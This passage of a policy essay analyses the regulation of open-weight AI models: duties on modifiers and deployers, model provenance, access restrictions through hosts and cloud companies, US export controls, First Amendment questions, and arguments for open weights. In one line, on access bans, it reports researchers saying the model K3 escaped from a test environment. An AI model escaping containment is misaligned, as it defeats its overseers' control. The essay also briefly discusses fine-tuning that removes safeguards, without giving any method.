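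It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, finds no express answer in the Act or the guidelines. It infers that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps when the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed, so the provider could have to keep its documentation up to date for models it has never seen.

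Orrick advises providers to solve this by contract, for example by requiring customers to report modifications, submit to audits and pay any fines they cause. That is practical for a hosted model with known customers. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may never learn who modifies its model, and it could lose the Act's open-source exemption if it imposes heavy contractual conditions. The Commission does accept proportionate licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety.

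Orrick also notes that the guidelines leave unclear whether a company must add up its successive modifications, and recommends that companies keep a running total. The same uncertainty arises when several companies modify a model in turn. Each could use well under one third of the original compute, even if the final model differs greatly from the first.

An alternative would be to test how far the model's behaviour has changed. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has examined two ways to estimate this. The first is to compare the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. The second is to use indirect measures, such as the compute and data used in the modification. The first method could detect a dangerous change that used little compute or data. However, the Joint Research Centre found it hard to say how much change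 should make a model legally new, and recommended experiments to check how well the indirect measures predict changes in behaviour.

### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

Williams and colleagues, who would begin with duties on original developers, also considered how a government could later add a small group of modifiers. They would want the duties to reach only people whose changes could create unacceptable risk, and only where a duty on the modifier would help to reduce it. No single measure picks out these people reliably:

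| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or number of employees | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Control over the weights | Selects people who may be better able to reduce risks | Misses changes made through a hosted service |
| Compute, money or data used | Relatively easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; modifiers can stop just below the limit |
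| Subject of the fine-tuning data | Can target dangerous fields, such as biological weapons | Hard to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safety features | A fairly good guide to some risks | Does not show how extensive the change was |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Requires testing after the modification |

They therefore suggest combining several criteria. A modifier could come under regulation only if the original model was already regulated. It would then have duties if it had intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or if it had some other reason to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks relevant to a dangerous field, or the use of a substantial amount of compute.

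Williams and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start by setting the compute threshold for modifiers at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. If the threshold for original models were 10^25 FLOP, the one for modifiers would be 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning in the example above would still be about 40,000 times too small. The proposal's main advantage over the EU rule is that it would cover the modifier anyway if the purpose of the fine-tuning was to remove a regulated model's safeguards, however little compute it used.

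The selected modifiers would have to register with an authority and describe their changes and their plans for the model. They would also have to show that the modification did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they had addressed the danger, perhaps by adding new safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption where the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, which would let researchers experiment freely on weaker models.

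A malicious modifier would not register, but failing to register would itself be an offence or a regulatory breach, so the authority could act before anybody used the model to cause harm. It would still have to find the modifier and, if the breach depended on intent or knowledge, prove that intent or knowledge. A knowledge test protects people who weaken safeguards by accident, but it also gives careless modifiers a reason not to check whether their changes have weakened them.

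### Duties on companies that deploy models

The AI Act has a separate rule for companies that put AI to sensitive uses, and this rule matches responsibility to control more closely. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool with it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that follow. This applies even if the company changed none of the model's weights, because it changed the system's purpose.

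The boundary is less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff might use it to summarise CVs, and some might ask it to compare candidates' skills but still rank the candidates by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems. But a high threshold would let a company get much the same help with recruitment without a provider's duties.

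AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence, make the rule harder to apply. An agent connected to a company's information systems might begin to do high-risk work even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. The rule in the Act applies to a person who changed the system's intended purpose, and in this case there may be no such person. CERRE asks for further guidance on who would be responsible. Under Buytaert's principle, it would probably be the people who gave the agent its access and permissions.

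Even that principle is hard to apply when harm comes from a combination of systems. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and its score influences a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that watches for deterioration after the operation. The third system's output helps a fourth to allocate beds. The first supplier then releases an update, covered by a plan for changes declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something different, so the systems that depend on them may perform worse although nobody has changed them. Each supplier controls its own product, but none of them may control the interaction. A law would have to give someone, perhaps the hospital, a specific duty to test the systems together.

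These rules have not yet taken effect. In May 2026 the EU's legislators reached a political agreement to postpone the high-risk duties until late 2027 or 2028. Even once in force, the rules would do little about the most serious misuse, because they regulate AI products in sensitive fields, not criminals who use a model to plan an attack.

Companies can also arrange their affairs to stay just outside a regulated category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A firm might try to place its product outside the AI Act, claim an exemption for research or open-source work, or fit itself into a category with lighter duties. For example, it could have an employee formally approve every recommendation an AI system makes, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to fall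 under the Act. People tend to rely too much on such recommendations, so the employee's approval might do little to make the system safer.

Yew and colleagues rely largely on precedents from other industries, because the Act was so new that they had few cases to draw on. One precedent is a Chrysler vehicle designed to count as a light truck to escape the stricter American environmental rules for passenger cars. AI companies also have a considerable incentive to avoid regulation, since the paper cites an estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. At present, modifiers have little reason to work around the one-third rule, because hardly any come near the threshold. If regulators lowered it, modifiers would have more reason to stop training just short of the limit or to divide the work between companies.

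### Tracing a derivative to its parent

To hold the right person responsible, a regulator has to know where a model came from and who changed it. EU food law requires each business to record who supplied a product and which businesses received it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a similar rule could require modifiers to record which model they started with and what they did to it. After a serious incident, investigators could then work back to the source and warn others who had built on the same model.

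No comparable record exists for open-weight models. Even a reliable count of the derivatives on Hugging Face would depend on uploaders declaring which models they started from. The usual place to declare this is the model card, a page of documentation that accompanies the files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three quarters of the 500 included some safety information. However, developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs or distilled it from another model. A company choosing a model therefore often cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from, or whether it inherited another model's faults.

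It is also hard to trace a finished model's history from the model itself. Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, because the ingredients are hard to separate once combined. An investigator who already suspects which parent model was used can compare the two sets of weights, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them nearly unchanged. This is less likely to work after heavy retraining or merging. It fails for distillation, where the student model may share no weights with its teacher and the only clues are in its behaviour.

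Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" on which developers would name the models that influenced theirs, explain how they trained their model's safeguards and report safety tests. Buytaert would make hosts responsible for information about a model's origin and for the integrity of its files. A government could combine the two ideas by forbidding large hosts to distribute a derivative unless the uploader had completed such a card. This rule would be much easier to enforce than a duty on every modifier, but uploaders could lie or move to another site, and it would not affect people who never published their derivatives.

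### Lawsuits, licences and criminal offences

Some duties on modifiers and users need no new regulator. Tort law already requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Williams and colleagues note that tort law may suit modifiers better than original developers in one respect, because a modifier often has a specific use in mind and can more easily foresee what might go wrong. A company that adapts a model to advise patients should expect that bad medical advice could hurt someone. Legislatures could help victims by requiring courts to presume a developer responsible unless it shows otherwise. But contracts can shift the cost from one company to another, so the company that pays may not be the one that controlled the risk.

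Licences are a weaker tool than they appear. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, a document listing forbidden uses, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model. Such a licence can conflict with a use policy and may override it. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models carry permissive licences, and neither the licences nor the model cards mention the policy.

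Courts might also decline to enforce a use policy for other reasons. An open-source licence grants permission under copyright law without requiring the user's agreement, but a separate list of forbidden uses generally does require it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Copyright protection for model weights is also doubtful, since copyright requires a human author. Even a developer that won all these arguments would still need to discover the misuse. Chae and colleagues recommend new licences that incorporate the use policy, which would strengthen a developer's case against a known company but would not help it find an anonymous user.

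Criminal law can apply directly to the person who makes or uses a harmful model. The British government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill set out an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such an offence depends on what the modifier made the model do, regardless of the amount of compute involved. Police could act without proof that the model had injured a particular victim, and without relying on the original developer to enforce its licence.

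This approach would be harder to extend to other dangers. No legitimate product needs a model optimised to create child abuse imagery, but a company defending itself may need one trained to find software flaws. Williams and colleagues observe the same difficulty in biology, where there may be no clear line between data about weapons and data about ordinary research. A legislature could require proof that the modifier intended harm, which would protect legitimate researchers but make convictions less likely. It could also punish the deliberate removal of safeguards from the most capable models, with exceptions for approved research.

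### How weak duties could reduce safety

There is also an economic argument against placing duties only on the companies that adapt and deploy models. The original developer may do less safety work itself because it knows what the law requires of those companies.

Suppose safety could be scored from 0 to 10. Without regulation, a developer expects the companies that build products on its model to do little safety work, so it brings the model to 6. The product builders add 2 points, and customers get a product that scores 8. The government then requires every product builder to reach at least 7. The developer can now stop at 4, because the builders must add 3 points to stay in business. It will do so if it saves more on safety work than it loses in sales, and a law intended to improve safety will then have lowered the product's score from 8 to 7.

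The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the circumstances. Product builders might refuse to buy a less safe model if they had good alternatives, and the developer might care about its reputation. A stricter standard could also reverse the effect, since a requirement of 9 would leave customers better off than before even if the builders did most of the additional work. The danger is a standard so weak that the industry would have exceeded it without a law.

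For open-weight models, the product's score could understate the loss. Law-abiding product builders would make up for some of the developer's neglect, but anyone who downloaded the original weights would get a model that scores 4 instead of 6. A minimum standard for the original developer, such as the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, would limit this loss.

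## The case for restricting access to models

Italy banned the DeepSeek app in January 2025, but people there could still download the Chinese company's model weights from sites including Hugging Face. DeepSeek was hard for European regulators to reach, whereas Hugging Face has an office in Paris. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that Europe has neglected the sites that distribute models.

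Supporters of access restrictions argue that a government unable to enforce rules against a model's developer can still enforce them against the companies that distribute the model. Most people get models through a fairly small number of hosts, cloud companies, app stores and software suppliers, and these companies have assets and customers to lose.

CEPS doubts that the EU AI Act achieves much by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative, because the representative has no control over copies of a model file. It also rejects banning the file itself, because the file would keep spreading through mirror sites and file-sharing networks in other countries. It would instead impose duties on hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which it calls "the chokepoint the file actually passes through". It wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself, without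 relying on developers' reports.

MacCarthy similarly argues that the US government could enforce a ban on models that fail safety tests by working through hosts and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The usual objection, which he quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people ignore the law. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them.

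These comparisons support restricting access to differing degrees. Guns are physical objects, so they can't be copied as model weights can. Child abuse images are closer to weights, and laws against them make hosts remove the files, but prosecutors can also charge people merely for possessing them. Copyright is the least encouraging example, since pirated films remain easy to find.

A ban would also affect law-abiding users first. This is useful if ordinary use is dangerous, which is part of MacCarthy's concern. He cites cybersecurity researchers who say K3 escaped from a test environment, so a careless company could have an accident with such a model. A ban helps against deliberate attackers only if they need a large host or cloud company. Few criminals own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, but many harmful models are much smaller. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a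 US government review of open weights, notes that people make AI-generated child abuse material with models that have far fewer than 10 billion parameters. Models of that size can run on a home computer.

Congress has already taken this approach with TikTok, in a 2024 law that prohibited American app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement. The precedent shows that American law can regulate intermediaries when the owner is abroad. But unlike TikTok, a downloaded model does not depend on servers or regular updates.

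Even some opponents of export controls accept part of the case for restricting access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for preserving open models and abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but it also says that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

### Hosts and app stores

A removal duty would require sites that host model files to delete any model the regulator bans and block new uploads of it. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. However, changing a single weight changes the hash, and modifiers routinely retrain or compress models before uploading them. To catch modified copies, the host would have to compare the weights themselves or trust what uploaders declare.

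The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept and decide on reports of illegal content, so CEPS slightly overstates the regulatory gap when it describes Hugging Face as having no regulatory mandate. But to act on a report about a model, a host needs to know whether the model is illegal, and it can hardly judge for itself whether a model would give serious help with a cyberattack. A duty to remove illegal models therefore depends on a public authority that can test models quickly.

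Hosts could also restrict a model without removing it. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests giving only vetted researchers access to higher-risk models, such as those that could help design biological weapons. These researchers would still get all the components they need for their work, and lower-risk models would remain open to everyone. A host could check each applicant before allowing a download, but it could not stop an approved researcher from sharing the file.

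Neither duty would affect copies that people have already downloaded, or hosts outside the government's reach. Alibaba's ModelScope, a large model host in China, has little reason to obey an American or European removal order.

App stores matter less, because ordering Apple and Google to remove a developer's chatbot has no effect on the availability of the model's weights. Such an order does make the chatbot harder for the general public to install, and it reduces the personal data that users send to the developer.

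### Cloud companies

A cloud company that sells ready-made access to K3 knows which model it is running, so a government could forbid it to offer certain models. But many customers rent machines and install their own software. The cloud company usually does not know what they run, and inspecting their work would alarm businesses that keep confidential data on its machines.

Identity checks are a less intrusive option. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting requirement was based. Identity checks can exclude known criminals and give investigators a name after an attack, but they do not reveal what a customer intends to do, and a customer can evade them by using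 a front company.

The US Commerce Department's November 2026 chip rule gives data centres a strong reason to know their customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence.

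"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running K3 on 64 of them would use about a twelfth of that. The rule can therefore hinder a Chinese laboratory that wants to train a large model or serve many customers, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips to run a copy of K3. It also depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on how the customer uses the chips, so it would not affect an American or European criminal.

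MacCarthy admits that data centres, AI companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real weakness of his plan. He proposes to address this through cooperation with other governments, above all China's.

### Government buyers

A government can also refuse to use certain models itself. Texas and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such a ban applies only to officials, and it is easy to enforce because the government controls the devices. The government also doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous to the public, since it may choose its own suppliers.

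Banning an app may not stop officials from using a contractor's product that contains the same company's model weights. A procurement rule could address this by requiring contractors to certify that their products contain no Chinese models. But contractors would need to know where the models came from, which is not always obvious. An agency that bought Cursor's coding tool in 2026 might not have realised that the tool relied on a model from Moonshot.

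Large buyers can also influence which models succeed. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecommunications strategy. In this account, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell related products and services, and benefit when customers come to depend on them. A procurement ban would deny these companies some of those customers. This argument concerns dependence on China, however, and a procurement ban would not stop an attacker from downloading the weights.

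### The Entity List

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict its suppliers. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out the bureau's legal authority to list foreign organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The listing itself would not prohibit Americans from receiving what the company has published.

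For this reason, the claim by Axios's source that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models seems too strong. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, in January 2025. Zhipu kept publishing weights, including those of GLM-5.2, which US government testers later examined. A listing might still persuade cautious American companies to avoid a model, and it could interfere with any business that involves sending the developer controlled technology. Sanctions would go further by prohibiting most dealings with the company in either direction.

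A listing can also miss related companies, because under long-standing policy it applies only to the organisations and addresses named. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but suspended it during trade negotiations with China and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also records that use of the list has varied, with BIS adding 82 organisations in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, then none in the first half of 2026.

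Some legislators would prefer a complete ban. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would prohibit importing AI models from China and exporting models to it, including open ones. Such a law would bind every American user, and the government would have to either monitor downloads or rely on people to comply voluntarily.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls normally regulate what leaves a country, so they could stop an American company from sending weights abroad but are poorly suited to keeping Chinese weights out of the United States.

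The main American statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. As Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. An American item not on the list may still need a licence if it is going to a prohibited user or will be put to a prohibited use.

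In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created a classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Exporting closed weights above the threshold would have required a licence for any destination. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the exclusions:

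| Weights | Controlled under ECCN 4E091? |
|---|---|
| Published, whatever the training compute | No |
| Closed, trained with 10^26 operations or fewer | No |
| Closed, trained with less compute than the largest published model | No |
| Closed, built on a published model with limited additional training | No |
| Other closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes |

The limit on additional training was 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose the largest published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed no licence, although it exceeded the basic threshold. A company could also have trained the published model for about another 3 × 10^25 operations, kept the new weights private and exported them without a licence.

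These exclusions weakened the control each time somebody published a larger model. This made some sense, because withholding a model from foreigners achieves little if they can download a comparable one. But the rule compared models by compute, so a closed model that used its compute more efficiently could have escaped control despite being much more capable than any published model. BIS acknowledged at the time that it knew of no existing model that met the criteria.

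BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some weights produced abroad, through a "foreign direct product" rule. Such rules extend American jurisdiction to foreign items made with certain American technology. The provision could have mattered for a closed model trained in another country on American chips, but it would not have applied to K3 once Moonshot published the weights.

The control, ECCN 4E091, never had practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply fully, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. This was only a promise not to enforce it, and the control stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

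BIS still has other powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS can also tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department used both powers in June 2026 to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two hosted models. For a more general rule, it could describe the models that concern it and place them in a temporary category called 0Y521.

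It is doubtful that these powers cover the use of a hosted model. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that authority. Sending a copy of the weights abroad fits the ordinary meaning of an export much better.

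American export regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Under the 2025 rule, an American developer might therefore have needed an export licence to send its weights to one company in France, but could have published them worldwide without one. WilmerHale notes that whether an open-weight model qualified for this exemption would depend on the model's own licence. A developer that let people download a model but forbade them to redistribute it might not have qualified.

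The government could narrow this exclusion, as it has done for some encryption software, and then require American developers to obtain a licence before publishing weights. This requirement could not recover weights already in circulation or prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own. NTIA similarly concluded that the risks would persist under restrictions on open weights in general if other countries capable of developing such models did not adopt similar rules.

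The 2018 Act requires officials to consider this problem before they control an emerging technology. They must weigh its development abroad, how controls would affect development in the United States, and how well controls would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this test. Just Security's article on export controls also objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access without addressing misuse by Americans.

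Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Given what the law lets a government control, the likely candidates are unpublished weights, the chips needed to train and run models, and contracts that require a company to send controlled technology abroad. A public download page is a poor candidate, particularly when the developer and the file are both Chinese.

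### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. If publishing weights is speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint.

The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled two to one in his favour. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials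 too much discretion without prompt court review. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

These rulings are weaker precedents than people sometimes suppose. The California court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never decided the question.

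Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to communicate with each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. A programmer could read Bernstein's code and understand his method, but nobody can learn much by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. Researchers can, however, analyse weights with software.

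An article in Lawfare argues, on the contrary, that language models are themselves "pure speech", because they are models of human expression, and that laws regulating them should face strict scrutiny. This standard requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass-casualty attacks would surely be a compelling interest, but the government would still have to show that its tests identified dangerous models accurately and that a less restrictive measure would not be enough.

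Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on what models produce. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. The first argument could matter for Chinese models, because American users can claim their own First Amendment rights even though a foreign laboratory generally cannot claim any for what it does abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

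Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are not well understood as messages from one human to another. A chatbot's output may favor Paul McCartney over the other Beatles even if its user and everyone at the company that built it disagree. But the article does not claim that every law on models or weights would be constitutional.

Whether courts would uphold a ban on a model would probably depend largely on the government's reason for it. Courts would very likely reject a ban imposed because a model repeats Chinese propaganda, since that would target ideas. Banning a model because it can break into computer networks looks more like regulating a dangerous tool. Bans based on biological risks are harder to classify, because the danger may lie in the information the model gives. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that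 the First Amendment applied but upheld the law because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data. That reason would support action against a Chinese chatbot app, but it would be much weaker against weights that an American company runs on its own machines, because they need not send any data to China.

The choice of policy instrument also matters, because some interfere far more directly than others with what private people may share. A government that declines to buy a model does not stop anyone else from publishing or using it, whereas one that orders hosts to remove a model, or requires a licence to publish it, restricts sharing itself.

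Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because if courts later ruled that weights were speech, a regime without such protections might collapse, possibly after developers had come to rely on it. Even if they ruled otherwise, the protections would guard against arbitrary licensing decisions.

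Protections for developers could follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. The Court allowed officials to review films before release only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof. The judge also had to rule promptly. Similar rules for model weights would require published test criteria and a short deadline, after which the developer could publish the weights unless the government had asked a court to stop it.

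Short deadlines are difficult for regulators, because testing a new model thoroughly can take weeks and some of the evidence about cyberattacks may be secret. But the developer could offer the model as a hosted service during the review, so a brief delay would harm it less than a film-maker who could not show the film at all. An American developer that published its weights 11 days after launch, as Moonshot did with K3, would lose nothing if the review finished within those 11 days.

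## The case for leaving models open and strengthening defences

A government can order a host to delete a model, but the people most determined to misuse it are the most likely to have kept a copy. Defenders of open models therefore expect restrictions to burden lawful users while attackers turn to private copies, foreign services or other models. They want governments to make likely targets harder to attack and to punish people who cause harm. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the main question is whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily.

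### The industry letter

Much of the AI industry endorsed this view in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. The first 25 signatories included NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, even though both offer mostly closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

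The signatories concede that open weights carry risks but oppose banning them. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that many outside researchers can look for faults in an open model, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Advocates of open models compare them with open-source software, which has long benefited from public scrutiny. The comparison works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in a web server, the people who run the server want to install the fix, but someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a better safeguard.

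The letter's economic argument is that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers. A business can use a cheap specialised model for routine work, keep its data on its own machines and change suppliers when it likes.

The signatories add that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The export controls of June 2026, for example, took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Such an order cannot switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. But open models can also share weaknesses. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and a hidden fault in a popular Qwen model could pass into many of them.

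### Where restricted users would go

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most detailed argument that restrictions displace risk. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes argues that if governments restricted open models without offering a supervised alternative, some users would get models through informal channels, some would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others would move to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then know less about how people use AI, even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

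Gomes's evidence is indirect. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations prohibited. American investigators also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how many people the restrictions deterred. The survey concerns workplace rules, which are much easier to break than a ban that closes off the main sources of a model.

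Banning a model can increase misuse if it drives people away from services that monitor them. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model through cloud services, which catch 30 of them, so 70 succeed. The government then bans the model. If 20 people give up and the other 80 move to places where nobody monitors them, 80 succeed and the ban has increased misuse. If 50 give up, only 50 succeed. In this simplified case, a ban reduces misuse only if it deters more people than monitoring would have caught.

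The argument is therefore strongest for models that people access through services that can monitor their use. It is weaker for weights that people already run privately, because a ban cannot make those users much less visible. How many users switch after a restriction is a separate empirical question.

Gomes suggests that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users where authorities can audit them, though people set on evading oversight would still leave. Gomes would prefer to leave weights widely available and build controls into the chips that run them. Gomes also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that users moving beyond oversight may cancel out the gain if governments restrict access without providing an alternative.

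Poorer countries would suffer much of the harm from restricting open models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. A government elsewhere usually can't train an advanced model, but it can download a small one, adapt it to local languages and run it on ordinary servers. Without open weights, it would have to run a weaker model or send its data to a foreign company.

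The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so one might answer that computing is getting cheaper. Gomes replies that this is the cost of using a finished model, while the computing needed for advanced training remains concentrated in a few countries. Cheap access to a foreign hosted service would also leave a government dependent on that service.

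This part of the argument applies more to broad restrictions than to narrow ones. Anthropic's testing proposal and the EU's systemic-risk duties would not cover most of the small models that a ministry can run on ordinary servers. A country with its own large data centre would lose more from a rule that covered only models as capable as K3.

### Sovereignty and Chinese models

Richer countries also worry about dependence. "AI sovereignty" usually means a country's control over how people build, deploy and govern AI within its borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes it as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, February 2026) attributed much of the idea's appeal to unease about US policy. Many countries fear that the US will change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage.

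The June export controls gave them a concrete reason for that fear. The next day China's Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare treats these releases as responses to the controls. The controls could plausibly explain the timing and the advertising, but Zhipu must have trained its model well before they were announced.

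Open weights already play a large part in national AI projects. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* examines an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they built their models, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least some of the work.

Opponents of American limits fear that such projects would increasingly choose Chinese models. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that stopping American open releases would redirect the world toward Chinese models without slowing China. After the June controls, Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin" (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

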